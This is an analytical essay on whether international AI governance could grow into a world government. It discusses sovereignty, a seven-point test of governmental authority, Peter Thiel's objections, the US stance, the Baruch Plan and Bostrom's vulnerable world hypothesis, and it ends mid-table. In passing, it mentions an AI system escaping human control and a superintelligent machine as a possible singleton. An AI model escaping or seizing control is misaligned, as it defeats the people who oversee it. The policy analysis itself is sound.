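# Can global AI governance avoid becoming a world government?

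## What would make an international body a world government

World government means a single political authority over all of humanity. Dante wanted a universal emperor to keep the peace among kings, and after the atomic bombings of 1945 Albert Einstein and a movement of world federalists wanted a global authority strong enough to control armaments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006). In current debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the term needs a narrower meaning: a single authority that can make and enforce binding rules on all states without their consent, and that no state can lawfully leave. Global governance is a much looser term for the rules, bodies and habits of cooperation that cross borders, with or without a central authority. Most proposals for international control of AI call for global governance, and their critics fear that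 it would grow into a world government.

The case for governing AI above the level of the state starts with the fact that models cross borders. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expected countries to do much of the regulating themselves, but pointed out that they cannot easily contain access to many models within their borders. A model built by a foreign company can expose a state to all the dangers they list, including disinformation, weaker cybersecurity and easier access to biological weapons. A government that slows its own developers before others do may also lose the lead to a rival. Klein and Patrick report that Chinese policymakers had already relaxed some of their rules for fear of stifling industry, and that France, Germany and Italy had similar misgivings about strict European rules for large general-purpose models.

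Few actors control frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of countries develop the advanced systems and the chips that run them. Within those countries, the work favours large firms. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) explains that the best models require huge amounts of data, computing power and scarce talent. An agreement among a few governments might therefore be enough to restrain the technology, which makes a strong international body look more feasible for AI than for, say, carbon emissions. Such an agreement would also leave most of the world under rules it had little part in writing. In 2023, three founders of OpenAI proposed an equivalent for superintelligence of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres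 supported the idea.

### Sovereignty as a right and as an ability

Critics of such a body usually say it would deprive states of sovereignty, meaning their recognised right to decide matters within their territory and to answer only to rules they have accepted. The word has other meanings too, and arguments about AI often shift between them. *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (Krasner, 2001) distinguishes four kinds of sovereignty. "Interdependence sovereignty" is the ability to control what crosses the border. "Domestic sovereignty" is the structure of authority inside a state and how well that authority works. "Vattelian sovereignty", named after the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel, is the exclusion of outside authorities from a state's internal affairs. "International legal sovereignty" is recognition by other states and the capacity to sign treaties with them.

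The first of these is only about control. A state may be unable to police its border even though nobody disputes its right to do so. The last is about status and rules. Krasner argues that a state can have one kind without the others. Congo in the 1990s was recognized abroad but had little effective authority at home. The eastern European states of the Cold War were also recognized, but the Soviet Union deeply penetrated their domestic institutions. Members of the European Union (EU) used their treaty-making power to set up institutions, including a court, with authority over the members themselves.

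Applied to AI, the distinction shows that the two sides of the argument often worry about different losses. When a dangerous model spreads across a border, the receiving state loses control but keeps all its legal rights. If that state uses its legal sovereignty to join a treaty that lets foreign inspectors into its data centres, it gives up some exclusive authority in the hope of regaining some control. A French government commission, quoted by Srivastava and Bullock, complained that the country's lag in AI "undermines our sovereignty". This complaint is about ability, which staying out of international bodies would not improve.

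### Delegation and pooling

States can hand over authority in two ways. Delegation means giving a task or decision to an international body's staff, experts or judges. Pooling means deciding jointly by majority, so that a state can lose the vote and still have to comply. In *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (2014), Hooghe and Marks measured both across 72 organisations.

The Andean Community, a bloc of South American states, is a clear example of delegation. Its general secretariat drafts most legislation, prepares the annual budget and can take member governments to the Andean Court, but the members have kept national vetoes over final decisions. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping safety, is an example of pooling. Its member states decide on regulations and the budget by simple majority, with one vote each, while its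 staff of about 300 mostly provide secretarial support.

A state that delegates authority risks the staff pursuing their own agenda, while a state that pools it risks being outvoted by other states. Hooghe and Marks quote the political scientist David Lake, who thought that much of the public worry about international organisations is really about pooling, although people talk as if it were about delegation. An AI agency with powerful inspectors and a veto for each member state would raise worries about delegation but hardly any about pooling.

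### From governance to a singleton

Hooghe (2017), in *International Authority*, notes that "government" implies a hierarchy, whereas "governance" leaves open whether there is one. Two older forms, the confederation and the federation, lie between loose cooperation and a world state. A confederation is a standing league of states that keep their sovereignty and act together by agreement. Immanuel Kant proposed such a league for perpetual peace, although he called it a federation. It would secure each member's freedom without acquiring "any power like that of a state". A federation in the modern sense divides powers between a central government and regional ones, and both act directly on citizens. Joining a federation is a far bigger step than joining a confederation. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, in its *Judgment of 30 June 2009* on the EU's Lisbon Treaty, held that entering a European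 federation would transfer sovereignty irrevocably, and that only the German people, deciding directly, could approve it.

A world government would extend federal or unitary authority to every country. Writers disagree about how much of that authority it needs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several versions. The legal scholar Richard Falk required at least compulsory settlement of disputes, general disarmament of states, a global legislature with means of enforcement, and some central leadership. The political philosopher John Rawls meant a unified regime with the legal powers that central governments normally have. The political scientist Alexander Wendt asked for less. His world state would hold a global monopoly on legitimate organised violence, but it could let countries keep their armies, leave culture and local politics alone, and do without a single leader who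 has the final say. A body could therefore meet Wendt's definition while falling well short of Falk's.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of a "singleton" is broader and more abstract. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that had spread everywhere and that its followers enforced on everyone else. Bostrom describes world government as one type of singleton among many, and thinks a good singleton could solve some global coordination problems.

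That classification seems slightly too neat, because a singleton by definition has effective control, while a government may have legal authority without it. Rawls feared a world government presiding over a "fragile empire torn by frequent civil strife". Such a regime would legally be a world government but would not be a singleton. Conversely, a state or company with a decisive technological lead might become a singleton without any treaty, vote or international office.

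### The seven-point test

Since the definitions differ, a checklist is more useful than another definition. The seven-point test below is for judging how close a body comes to being a world government. It has no official standing, and combines the sociologist Max Weber's account of the state with ideas from international and constitutional law. The answers are matters of degree, which fits Weber's own view. Anter (2025), in *Max Weber's Degree-Based Concept of the State*, credits Weber with first formulating the insight that statehood is a matter of degree.

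1. Membership is compulsory. The body has authority over states whether or not they agreed to join. In lines from *Economy and Society* that the writer Brian Colwell excerpts online, Weber separates voluntary associations, which claim authority only over people who chose to join, from compulsory organisations, and puts the state among the latter.
2. The field of action is open-ended. Weber (1919), in *Politics as a Vocation*, argued that no particular purpose defines the state. A postal agency or a shipping agency, by contrast, has a purpose and little else. Subsidiarity, the principle that a higher level should act only where lower levels cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves, is one proposed restraint here.
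3. The body decides the limits of its own powers. German lawyers call this *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. The Federal Constitutional Court held that Germany's constitution forbids giving it to the EU, which may exercise only the powers its members have conferred. The court also warned that vaguely worded powers, if institutions can stretch them without outside review, lead in this direction.
4. It binds dissenting states by majority. This is pooling with real consequences: the outvoted state must obey, and cannot escape by declining to ratify.
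5. It acts directly on persons and firms. An AI body with this power could license or fine a developer itself. Without it, the body would have to ask the developer's government to act.
6. It has its own force and revenue. Weber defined the modern state by its successful claim to a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in its territory. Revenue belongs beside force because a body that must ask members for money each year depends on their goodwill. The size of the budget matters less, since, as Hooghe observes, how much an organisation spends is a poor guide to its power over how to spend it.
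7. There is no lawful exit. For the German court, a country that left the EU would be ending a voluntary and revocable commitment. It would not be seceding from a state.

Two easy cases show how the test works. The Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874 and now a United Nations agency, sets the rules for delivering mail between countries. The federal government of the United States is clearly a government over fifty states.

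| Point | Universal Postal Union | US federal government |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compulsory membership | Absent: countries choose to join | Mostly present: the founding states ratified the Constitution, but Washington governed many later states as territories first |
| 2. Open-ended field | Absent: postal services | Partly present: the Constitution lists federal powers, but courts have read the list broadly |
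| 3. Decides its own limits | Absent: member countries write and amend its constitution | Mostly present: the Supreme Court, itself a federal body, settles disputes over federal power, though amendments need the states |
| 4. Binds dissenters by majority | Partly present: members adopt postal rules by vote, with room for reservations | Present |
| 5. Acts on persons and firms | Absent: it works through governments and their postal operators | Present: federal taxes and criminal law apply to individuals |
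| 6. Own force and revenue | Absent: no police, and members' contributions pay for it | Present |
| 7. No lawful exit | Absent: a member can leave after a year's notice | Present: in *Texas v. White* (1869) the Supreme Court ruled out unilateral secession |

The two columns differ greatly, as they should, but neither is uniform. Even the most harmless international body can outvote a member on a postal rule, and even a mature federal state is supposed to stay within a written list of powers. A single "present" is therefore weak evidence. The example of the United States also shows that the test measures the kind of authority a body has but does not measure its reach. A world government would need to meet most of the seven points and have authority over all of the world's states.

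Adding up the points to make a score would be a mistake, because points 3 and 7 matter more than the others. As long as members can leave, and only they can enlarge the body's powers, they can in principle take back whatever they have given up under the other five. But on Hooghe's account, an organisation can still exercise real authority over a state that keeps its legal right to leave, so British opponents of EU membership were right that the EU limited Parliament's authority, even though Parliament stayed sovereign in law. It is reasonable to object to how much a body constrains its members while they stay, but that is a different objection from calling it a world government.

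The test covers only formal powers, so it can miss other forms of foreign control. Krasner's eastern European states lost their autonomy to a foreign power while keeping their recognition as sovereign states. A dominant country that dictated AI policy to its allies would meet none of the seven points unless it worked through an institution.

### Why more governance can leave a world state no closer

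The best available data suggest that at least some of the seven points do not rise and fall together, so that an international body can gain power on one without gaining it on another. Across the 72 organisations that Hooghe and Marks scored for 2010, delegation and pooling had almost no correlation (0.02). The EU had the most delegation, while the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank had the most pooling. The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation scored zero on both. It decides by consensus, and its conventions bind only the members that ratify them.

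Some features make others less likely. Hooghe and Marks found that organisations with a broad range of policies tend to delegate more and pool less. Their explanation is that a wide remit makes an independent secretariat more useful, but also makes it more likely that a majority vote will one day embarrass a government at home, so governments keep their vetoes. In terms of the test, states have been least willing to accept point 4 where point 2 is strongest. This offers some reassurance to anyone who fears a single body with an open-ended field and majority rule, but organisations with large memberships tended to both delegate and pool more, and a global AI body would presumably have a large membership. The data also cover only one year and do not measure armed force or the right to leave.

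The EU also illustrates this independence. It can outvote its members on many subjects and its law applies directly to individuals and companies, so it meets points 4 and 5 about as fully as a federal government does. But it has no army of its own, its members decide which powers it has, and they may leave. In 1946 Einstein proposed nearly the opposite, a world government that would settle conflicts between nations by judicial decision and have sole control of offensive weapons. It would have had fewer tasks than the EU but stood much closer to a world state, because a body that holds all the offensive weapons is very hard to defy, even if its constitution allows members to leave. The world could add dozens of technical agencies like the Universal Postal Union, for AI standards, incident reports or shared safety research, and have much more governance without coming any closer to what Einstein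 proposed.

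## The case for refusing any global authority over AI

Peter Thiel, the American investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analytics company Palantir, doubts that frightened governments would settle for technical agencies. He argues that people who fear a catastrophe could accept a single totalitarian state in exchange for safety, and that they worry far too little about that outcome. The US government also rejects global governance of AI, but for mostly different reasons, so evidence that weakens one case may not weaken the other.

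### Thiel's argument and its secular core

Thiel set out the argument at length in an interview recorded in October 2024 by the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. He begins with two stories written more than a century ago, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, in which the Antichrist, the false saviour of Christian prophecy, becomes ruler of the world. Neither writer gives a convincing reason for people to submit. Thiel thinks this is because nobody in 1900 could imagine weapons on an apocalyptic scale. People have been able to since 1945, so he argues that a would-be world ruler could now win power by "talking about Armageddon all the time" and then promising "peace and safety", a phrase from one of St Paul's letters.

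Thiel and Sam Wolfe recall earlier calls for global authority in *Voyages to the End of the World*, a 2025 essay for the religious magazine First Things. They cite *One World* (1943), a bestseller in which the former presidential candidate Wendell Willkie argued for world government, and a 1946 film that presented worldwide control of atomic energy as a matter of life or death. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer agreed at the time that permanent peace would require a world government. Thiel sees the same reasoning in today's warnings about AI. He called "one-world governance" the "default political solution" to existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) in a 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, quoted in *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist* (2025). On Joe Rogan's podcast, according to an excerpt in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, he said that global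 governance of the computing power behind AI "sounds even worse" than the dangers its supporters want to prevent.

None of this depends on believing in the Antichrist. Without the theology, the argument has four premises:

1. Fear of a technological catastrophe makes people willing to give up freedom for safety.
2. Because the danger crosses borders, the solution they turn to is a single world authority.
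3. Such an authority can control a technology like AI only if it can watch and police everyone.
4. An authority with that much reach, and with no rival outside it, would become a tyranny that nothing could end.

If all four are true, a global authority could be worse than all but the very worst disasters it is meant to prevent. The theology mainly adds a low opinion of human nature and a different way of putting the choice. Thiel told the Hoover Institution that "one world or none" sounds like a complete list of options, so people choose one world because nobody wants none. Even an atheist could accept that "Antichrist or Armageddon" sounds like two bad options, which leads people to look for a third.

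Thiel himself does not reject all international agreements. He accepts that the world cannot simply undo globalisation, and he would allow trade treaties if the negotiators do not believe in free trade and will hold out for better terms. He does not describe a comparable agreement on AI. His essay with Wolfe ends with the hope of a "narrow, third way", but does not describe one either.

### Whether fear leads to a world state

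The atomic age only half supports Thiel's claim about fear. People were frightened, and some of the most respected called for world government, but the major powers did not create one. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control of atomic energy in 1946, and Thiel and Wolfe themselves write that the Cold War pushed the "one world" project out of sight. They present President John F. Kennedy's speech at American University in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, as a revival of the idea. Within two months of that speech, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union responded to strong public demand for safety by signing a narrow treaty. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but it created no inspection body and let members withdraw on three months' notice.

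Thiel could fairly reply that nuclear deterrence gave the superpowers an alternative to world government that may not exist for AI. The threat of retaliation can restrain a rival state, but not an AI system that has escaped human control, and it does little to stop a small group that wants to build a biological weapon. Fear of AI might therefore push governments further toward world government than fear of the bomb did, especially after a disaster. However, the great powers kept their vetoes at the United Nations even after the atomic bombing of two Japanese cities.

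The claim about the default solution has a bigger problem. In the passage that Douthat's interview made famous, Thiel moves from a "one-world totalitarian state" to "one-world governance" in successive sentences, as if the two were much the same. But a body that inspected data centres with its members' consent would meet few of the seven points. It would grow into a world state only if international bodies tend to keep gaining powers until members can no longer control or leave them, which Thiel mostly takes for granted.

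Thiel did offer Douthat an example of regulation that spreads. He said the US Food and Drug Administration effectively regulates medicines for much of the world because other countries defer to its decisions, and that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar influence over reactor designs. These examples show that one cautious regulator can slow a technology far beyond its own country. But both are national agencies, no treaty gave them their influence abroad, and any country may lawfully approve a drug the FDA has rejected. Refusing to set up a global authority would not have prevented the spread of regulation that Thiel complains about.

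### How much reach control of AI would need

Thiel told the Hoover Institution that the authorities would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere" to stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI. He also expects subsidiarity to help little, because anything that people treat as an absolute priority, such as control of nuclear weapons, ends up being handled by the highest level of government.

Whether he is right depends on what the authority is trying to prevent. A worldwide ban on all dangerous AI programming might well need something close to his keystroke monitor. A limit on the largest training runs would need far less surveillance. These runs take huge numbers of specialised chips in a small number of data centres, so inspectors could monitor the chips without monitoring private citizens.

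This narrower kind of control might not stay narrow, though. Once a developer publishes a model, people can copy it and run it on ordinary commercial hardware, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. An agency that began by watching a few dozen sites might eventually have to watch thousands, or admit that it could no longer do its job. This is the best argument for Thiel's third premise, and it is stronger than his own, because technical progress could expand the agency's mandate even if every official were modest and honest.

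### Why a world tyranny might last

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant raised an early version of the worry about a world without rivals. He preferred separate states, even with the danger of war between them, to a single power that had absorbed the others into a universal monarchy. He thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would turn into a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. Kant proposed a league of states, so he was not against international institutions as such.

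The economist Bryan Caplan made the modern case in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes that Nick Bostrom co-edited. Caplan asked how the worst regimes of the twentieth century ended. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union and Maoist China survived their most brutal leaders, but the successors lost faith in the system and loosened it, partly because freer countries were visibly richer. A totalitarian world government would face no foreign armies or richer neighbours, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee. Caplan's rough guess was a 5% chance that such a government would arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years.

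Kant and Caplan both opposed a world state, but Kant expected it to fall apart, while Caplan feared it would last. Thiel seems to hold both views. He says that "there would be no outside left" and compares the world state to "East Germany with no escape", which is Caplan's point. But he also says that in the biblical accounts the one-world state "doesn't quite work" and Armageddon follows anyway. Caplan's fear matters much more to the case against a global authority, because humanity could in principle recover from a tyranny that collapsed. Technology has probably also made a world state more likely to last. Kant's despot had to govern distant provinces through officials who might disobey, whereas a modern one could use automated surveillance.

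Caplan's history explains how a tyranny survives once it exists, but it is much weaker evidence that a world authority would become tyrannical in the first place. For that, Thiel relies on Lord Acton's maxim that absolute power corrupts absolutely, and says that a world state would be "a power with no check". It would have no external check, but it could still have courts, elections and member states with their own police and armies. India has more people than the whole world had in 1800 and has changed governments by election many times, so size alone does not seem to make a government tyrannical. But India has neighbours, and Indians can leave. Nobody has ever tried to run a free government with no other countries outside it, so Thiel's worry about the lack of an external check is hard to confirm or dismiss.

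### Weighing the two dangers

Even someone who accepts all four premises has to weigh the danger of a world tyranny against the danger of having no authority strong enough to prevent a catastrophe. *There's no libertarian approach to preventing the end of the world* (2023), a Cambridge University researcher's reply to a speech by Thiel, calls it plausible that nuclear or biological weapons, climate change or emerging technologies such as AI could cause the collapse of civilisation or human extinction. If that is right, refusing any global authority over AI also carries a serious risk.

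Thiel has two answers. The first is that stopping technology is also dangerous. He argues that without growth, people can gain only at one another's expense, and politics tends to become nastier and more authoritarian. This is a reasonable objection to a general halt on technology, but a rule covering only a few of the most dangerous AI systems would leave most sources of growth alone. Second, he has rated AI's importance fairly modestly, telling Douthat that it was roughly on the scale of the internet in the late 1990s. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and the more powerful it becomes, the more harm a policy of refusal could do.

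His other answer is that people should worry much more about the world state "because no one's worried about it". Neglect is a good reason to study a danger, but it does not make the danger more likely. The claim that no one is worried is also out of date. Less than a year after the Hoover interview, a senior American official warned the Security Council about centralised control of AI.

### The US government's objection

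That official was Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who spoke at the Council's debate on AI in September 2025. According to the United Nations transcript, he rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control in global governance of AI", a wording that might leave room for decentralised governance. But Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* quoted the line as "centralized control and global governance", and a written US government statement to the UN that year also used "and". Kratsios removed the ambiguity in New Delhi in February 2026, when he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

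Kratsios's reasons are mainly about bureaucracy and national control. He argued in New Delhi that AI governance has to be local because it concerns the needs of particular people. In his view, rules that focus on speculative risks protect established companies, slow adoption and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He told governments not to join international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination", and offered them American technology to build their own AI capacity.

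Kratsios's position overlaps with Thiel's. He warned the Security Council that over-regulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest", and in New Delhi he spoke of "tyrannical control". Both men also think that fear is doing harm. But Kratsios did not predict that an AI agency would grow into a world state, and his objections would apply even to a small, slow agency that never gained new powers. The two also disagree about the risks. Thiel says that the dangers of AI are real and that a tyrant could exploit them, while Kratsios spoke at the UN of "so-called existential risk" and called the concern with it an ideological fixation. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise traces the administration's stance partly to doubt that AI poses risks large enough to justify global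 rules.

The two positions have different weak points. If international bodies rarely outgrow their mandates, Thiel's case is weaker, but Kratsios's is mostly unaffected. If AI causes a serious cross-border disaster, Kratsios will find it hard to keep calling the risk speculative, but Thiel could say that this was exactly the moment he had warned about.

By mid-2026 the administration's position left room for some cooperation. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said in June that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*. He also said the administration was discussing coordination with other countries against cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, but had not yet decided what to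 do. Such joint work on particular harms differs from global standards, which could constrain American companies and which rivals such as China might help to write. Nextgov notes that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported cooperation among like-minded nations, but complained of burdensome regulations and of Chinese companies' influence on surveillance standards. This concern about who writes the standards suggests that a world state was not the administration's main fear.

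"Centralized control" was an odd description of the annual dialogue on AI governance and the scientific panel that the UN had set up by then, since neither can make binding rules. The American objection makes more sense as a warning about where such efforts might lead, or as a refusal to give them any standing. Axios pointed out that refusal also carries a practical risk, because after an AI disaster the United States might find itself outside the agreements for dealing with it.

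The government's alternative should make Thiel uneasy too. Kratsios wants American AI to be the "gold standard" around the world. Thiel told the Hoover Institution that the United States was a natural candidate both for the Antichrist and for the force that holds the Antichrist back, since it was the centre of globalisation and of resistance to its bad forms. If a world state could grow out of one country's dominance, rejecting UN bodies would do little to prevent one.

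### Whether Thiel's interests matter

Several critics think the argument suits Thiel's investments too well. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, calls Thiel's Antichrist a composite of everyone who would constrain his portfolio, which includes AI companies and Palantir. The Catholic magazine Commonweal sees the argument as free-market fundamentalism tied to Christian doctrine. An essay from USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, finds it contradictory that Thiel warns of tyranny while Palantir is a leading supplier of government surveillance.

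The charge is a good reason to be careful with claims that rest on Thiel's personal judgement, such as his estimate of how much harm regulation does, but it cannot show that any of the four premises is false. Kant and Caplan had no stake in Palantir, and Caplan reached much the same conclusion about world government years before AI regulation was a serious political issue. Thiel's interests are also mixed, because a state that monitored every keystroke would be an enormous customer for surveillance software. The point about Palantir does have some force as a demand for consistency, because someone who fears total surveillance by a world government should also worry when national governments buy surveillance tools.

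Lichtenberg makes a better objection to the theology. He reports that Thiel regards climate activists and AI safety researchers as unwitting "legionnaires" of the Antichrist, and argues that nobody can discuss the design of a regulation in good faith on those terms. He is right, which is a reason to prefer the secular version. Lichtenberg is less reliable on the second First Things essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist* (2026), which he presents as a portrait of the Antichrist as a regulator. The essay is almost entirely about Pope Benedict XVI and his rivalry with the theologian Hans Küng, and mentions AI only once, in a list of dangers that young people fear.

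### Which premises the historical record can test

History can provide evidence for or against two parts of Thiel's argument. The first is that fear leads governments to give up real power. If so, the bodies they founded after wars, nuclear scares and epidemics should have stronger powers than those founded in calmer times. The second, which he leaves unstated, is that governance grows into government. If so, international bodies should regularly take on tasks their founders did not assign to them. It would be especially worrying if they also came to decide the limits of their own powers or made it harder for members to leave.

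The claim about total reach is partly a technical forecast. Nuclear and chemical inspections provide evidence on whether inspectors can control a dangerous technology without policing whole populations, but AI may be easier to copy and hide than nuclear or chemical technology. History can't settle the claim about permanent tyranny, because there has never been a world state, but it does offer evidence on how likely international bodies are to grow into one. If most of them have stayed within their mandates, or lost members who objected when they didn't, a world state would probably have to arise another way, such as through conquest by a country with a decisive lead in AI.

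## The case that only a world authority can contain dangerous technology

Some of the writers who take the idea of a strong world authority most seriously agree with Thiel about how much power it would need, but disagree with him about whether humanity can do without one. Their argument goes back to the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who wrote *Leviathan* (1651) to justify obedience to a government within one country. Hobbes did not think the same reasoning applied between countries.

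### From individuals to states

Hobbes starts from the fact that even a weak person can kill a strong one, so strength alone keeps nobody safe. People can promise to leave each other alone, but a promise gives little protection if the other side can break it without punishment. Anyone who fears an attack then has a reason to strike first, even if neither side wants a fight. Hobbes's solution is for everyone to obey a common power that can punish whoever breaks the peace.

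Hobbes thought kings could live without a common power above them because states were much harder to kill than individuals, as *Why a World State is Inevitable* (Wendt, 2003) explains. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that missiles and nuclear weapons have removed this difference. If a state can be destroyed in an afternoon, it is in the same position as Hobbes's individuals, so a technology that can destroy every state seems to require a power above all of them.

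The argument also depends on states being unable to check on each other. If two rivals could see everything in each other's arsenals, they might disarm together without a world authority. But a few hidden bombs could decide a war. According to Campbell Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* (2019), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought in 1946 that even a "99% guarantee" against Soviet cheating would not be enough. So the argument is strongest for weapons that are easy to hide and decisive in small numbers.

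Wendt reports two objections from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. One is that a nuclear aggressor, unlike a murderer in Hobbes's state of nature, cannot expect to survive the victim's retaliation, so deterrence may partly substitute for a common power. The other is that Hobbes explained why people should obey an existing government, not how frightened rivals could create one. The rivals would have to trust each other before they had a government to protect them, because whoever disarms first is at the mercy of the rest and somebody has to hold the new police force's weapons.

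Coeckelbergh (2024), in *The case for global governance of AI*, applies a Hobbesian argument to AI. Without a global authority, countries might race to develop the technology with little regard for safety or accountability, which could lead to insecurity, injustice or even totalitarianism. Coeckelbergh does not rely on this argument, because he thinks national and European rules already make the situation less bleak. But President Trump revoked one of the rules he cites, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, in January 2025, so national restraint may be more fragile than Coeckelbergh assumed. His own case is the moral one that regulation in some places does nothing for people who live elsewhere. That case supports many kinds of cooperation, including councils and ordinary treaties, and only the Hobbesian argument calls for a global authority.

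### The plan to put atomic energy under one owner

Governments came closest to acting on Hobbes's reasoning in 1946. Einstein's call for a world government had the support of the University of Chicago president Robert Hutchins and the columnist Dorothy Thompson, who believed that only such a government could prevent an atomic third world war. Craig recounts their campaign in an earlier essay, *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), and adds that the British philosopher Bertrand Russell once argued that waging war on the Soviet Union was the only way to get a world government in time. Conquest was a brutal answer to Kavka's question of how rivals could create a common power, but it did not require them to trust each other.

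The US government looked for a peaceful answer to the atomic bomb. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson, appointed in January 1946, submitted its report that March (letter of transmittal, Acheson 1946, in *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*). J. Robert Oppenheimer did most to shape the report, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The report recommended creating an international authority to own the technology and develop its peaceful uses, rather than simply outlawing the bomb.

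President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the idea of ownership. An International Atomic Development Authority would take control of the world's uranium and thorium. It would manage dangerous plants and own the fissionable material they produced, and nobody else could do research on atomic explosives. Countries and their citizens could do safer work, such as making radioactive tracers, under licence. Baruch thought this would make inspection much easier, because any dangerous plant the Authority did not run would be illegal and inspectors would not have to work out what its owners intended.

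Baruch's main addition was punishment, which he wanted to be immediate and certain. He insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He warned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might be able to build a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate. His plan's results on the seven-point test are as follows.

| Point | The Baruch Plan |
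|---|---|
| 1. Compulsory membership | Absent on paper: states would ratify a treaty, though the plan could work only if every state able to build a bomb joined |
| 2. Open-ended field | Mostly absent: atomic energy only, but Baruch hoped that success would lead to control of other weapons and perhaps of war itself |
| 3. Decides its own limits | Partly present: a charter would define its powers, but the Authority would help determine which activities counted as dangerous, and that line could move |
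| 4. Binds dissenters by majority | Present for punishment: no state could veto it |
| 5. Acts on persons and firms | Present: it would license private work, and Baruch suggested punishing individuals on the principles of the Nuremberg trials |
| 6. Own force and revenue | Mostly absent: Baruch proposed no army or tax, but the Authority would hold the materials for making bombs |
| 7. No lawful exit | Unsettled: Baruch set no rule for leaving, but a state that took back its plants would be committing a punishable offence |

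The Authority would not have been a world government, mainly because its field was narrow, but it would have come much closer to one than a technical agency does. Baruch was least clear about the two points that matter most, 3 and 7.

### Why the plan failed

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal within days. Its central demand, which Smith (1946) quoted in a telegram to Washington, was an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. The United States would give up its bombs only once a system of control was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. Gromyko also objected that removing the veto would violate the UN Charter. According to an official account held by the National Library of New Zealand, the Soviet side in later debates called the proposed agency an international trust that the United States would dominate through its reliable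 voting majority.

The Soviet Union had reason to fear both pooling and delegation. Other members would have outvoted it on punishment, and most of the inspectors on its territory would have come from the West. Craig adds that each government knew about the secret Soviet bomb project, so by signing, Stalin would have invited action against his country that he could not veto.

Craig also blames Washington. He argues that discoveries of Soviet espionage had already persuaded Truman and his advisers not to risk giving up the bomb, and that Truman turned to Baruch partly to avoid blame for failure. Time's *The Inflexibles* reported that three friendly governments, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, had also expressed displeasure at American inflexibility. However, a softer American offer might not have succeeded either. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International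 Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted its report, including the ban on vetoes, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The plan had failed by early 1947, according to the Department of Energy's *International Control*. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. In 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had inspectors but not the monopoly on dangerous work that Baruch had proposed.

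Kavka's second objection describes this failure well. The distrust that made a common power seem necessary also stopped the rivals from creating one.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The Baruch Plan dealt with a weapon that needs rare materials and large factories. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

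The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

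- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

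Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, which call for different remedies.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What could stabilise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it make devastation extremely likely | "Easy nukes" | Preventive policing everywhere, with global governance for states that refuse to do it |
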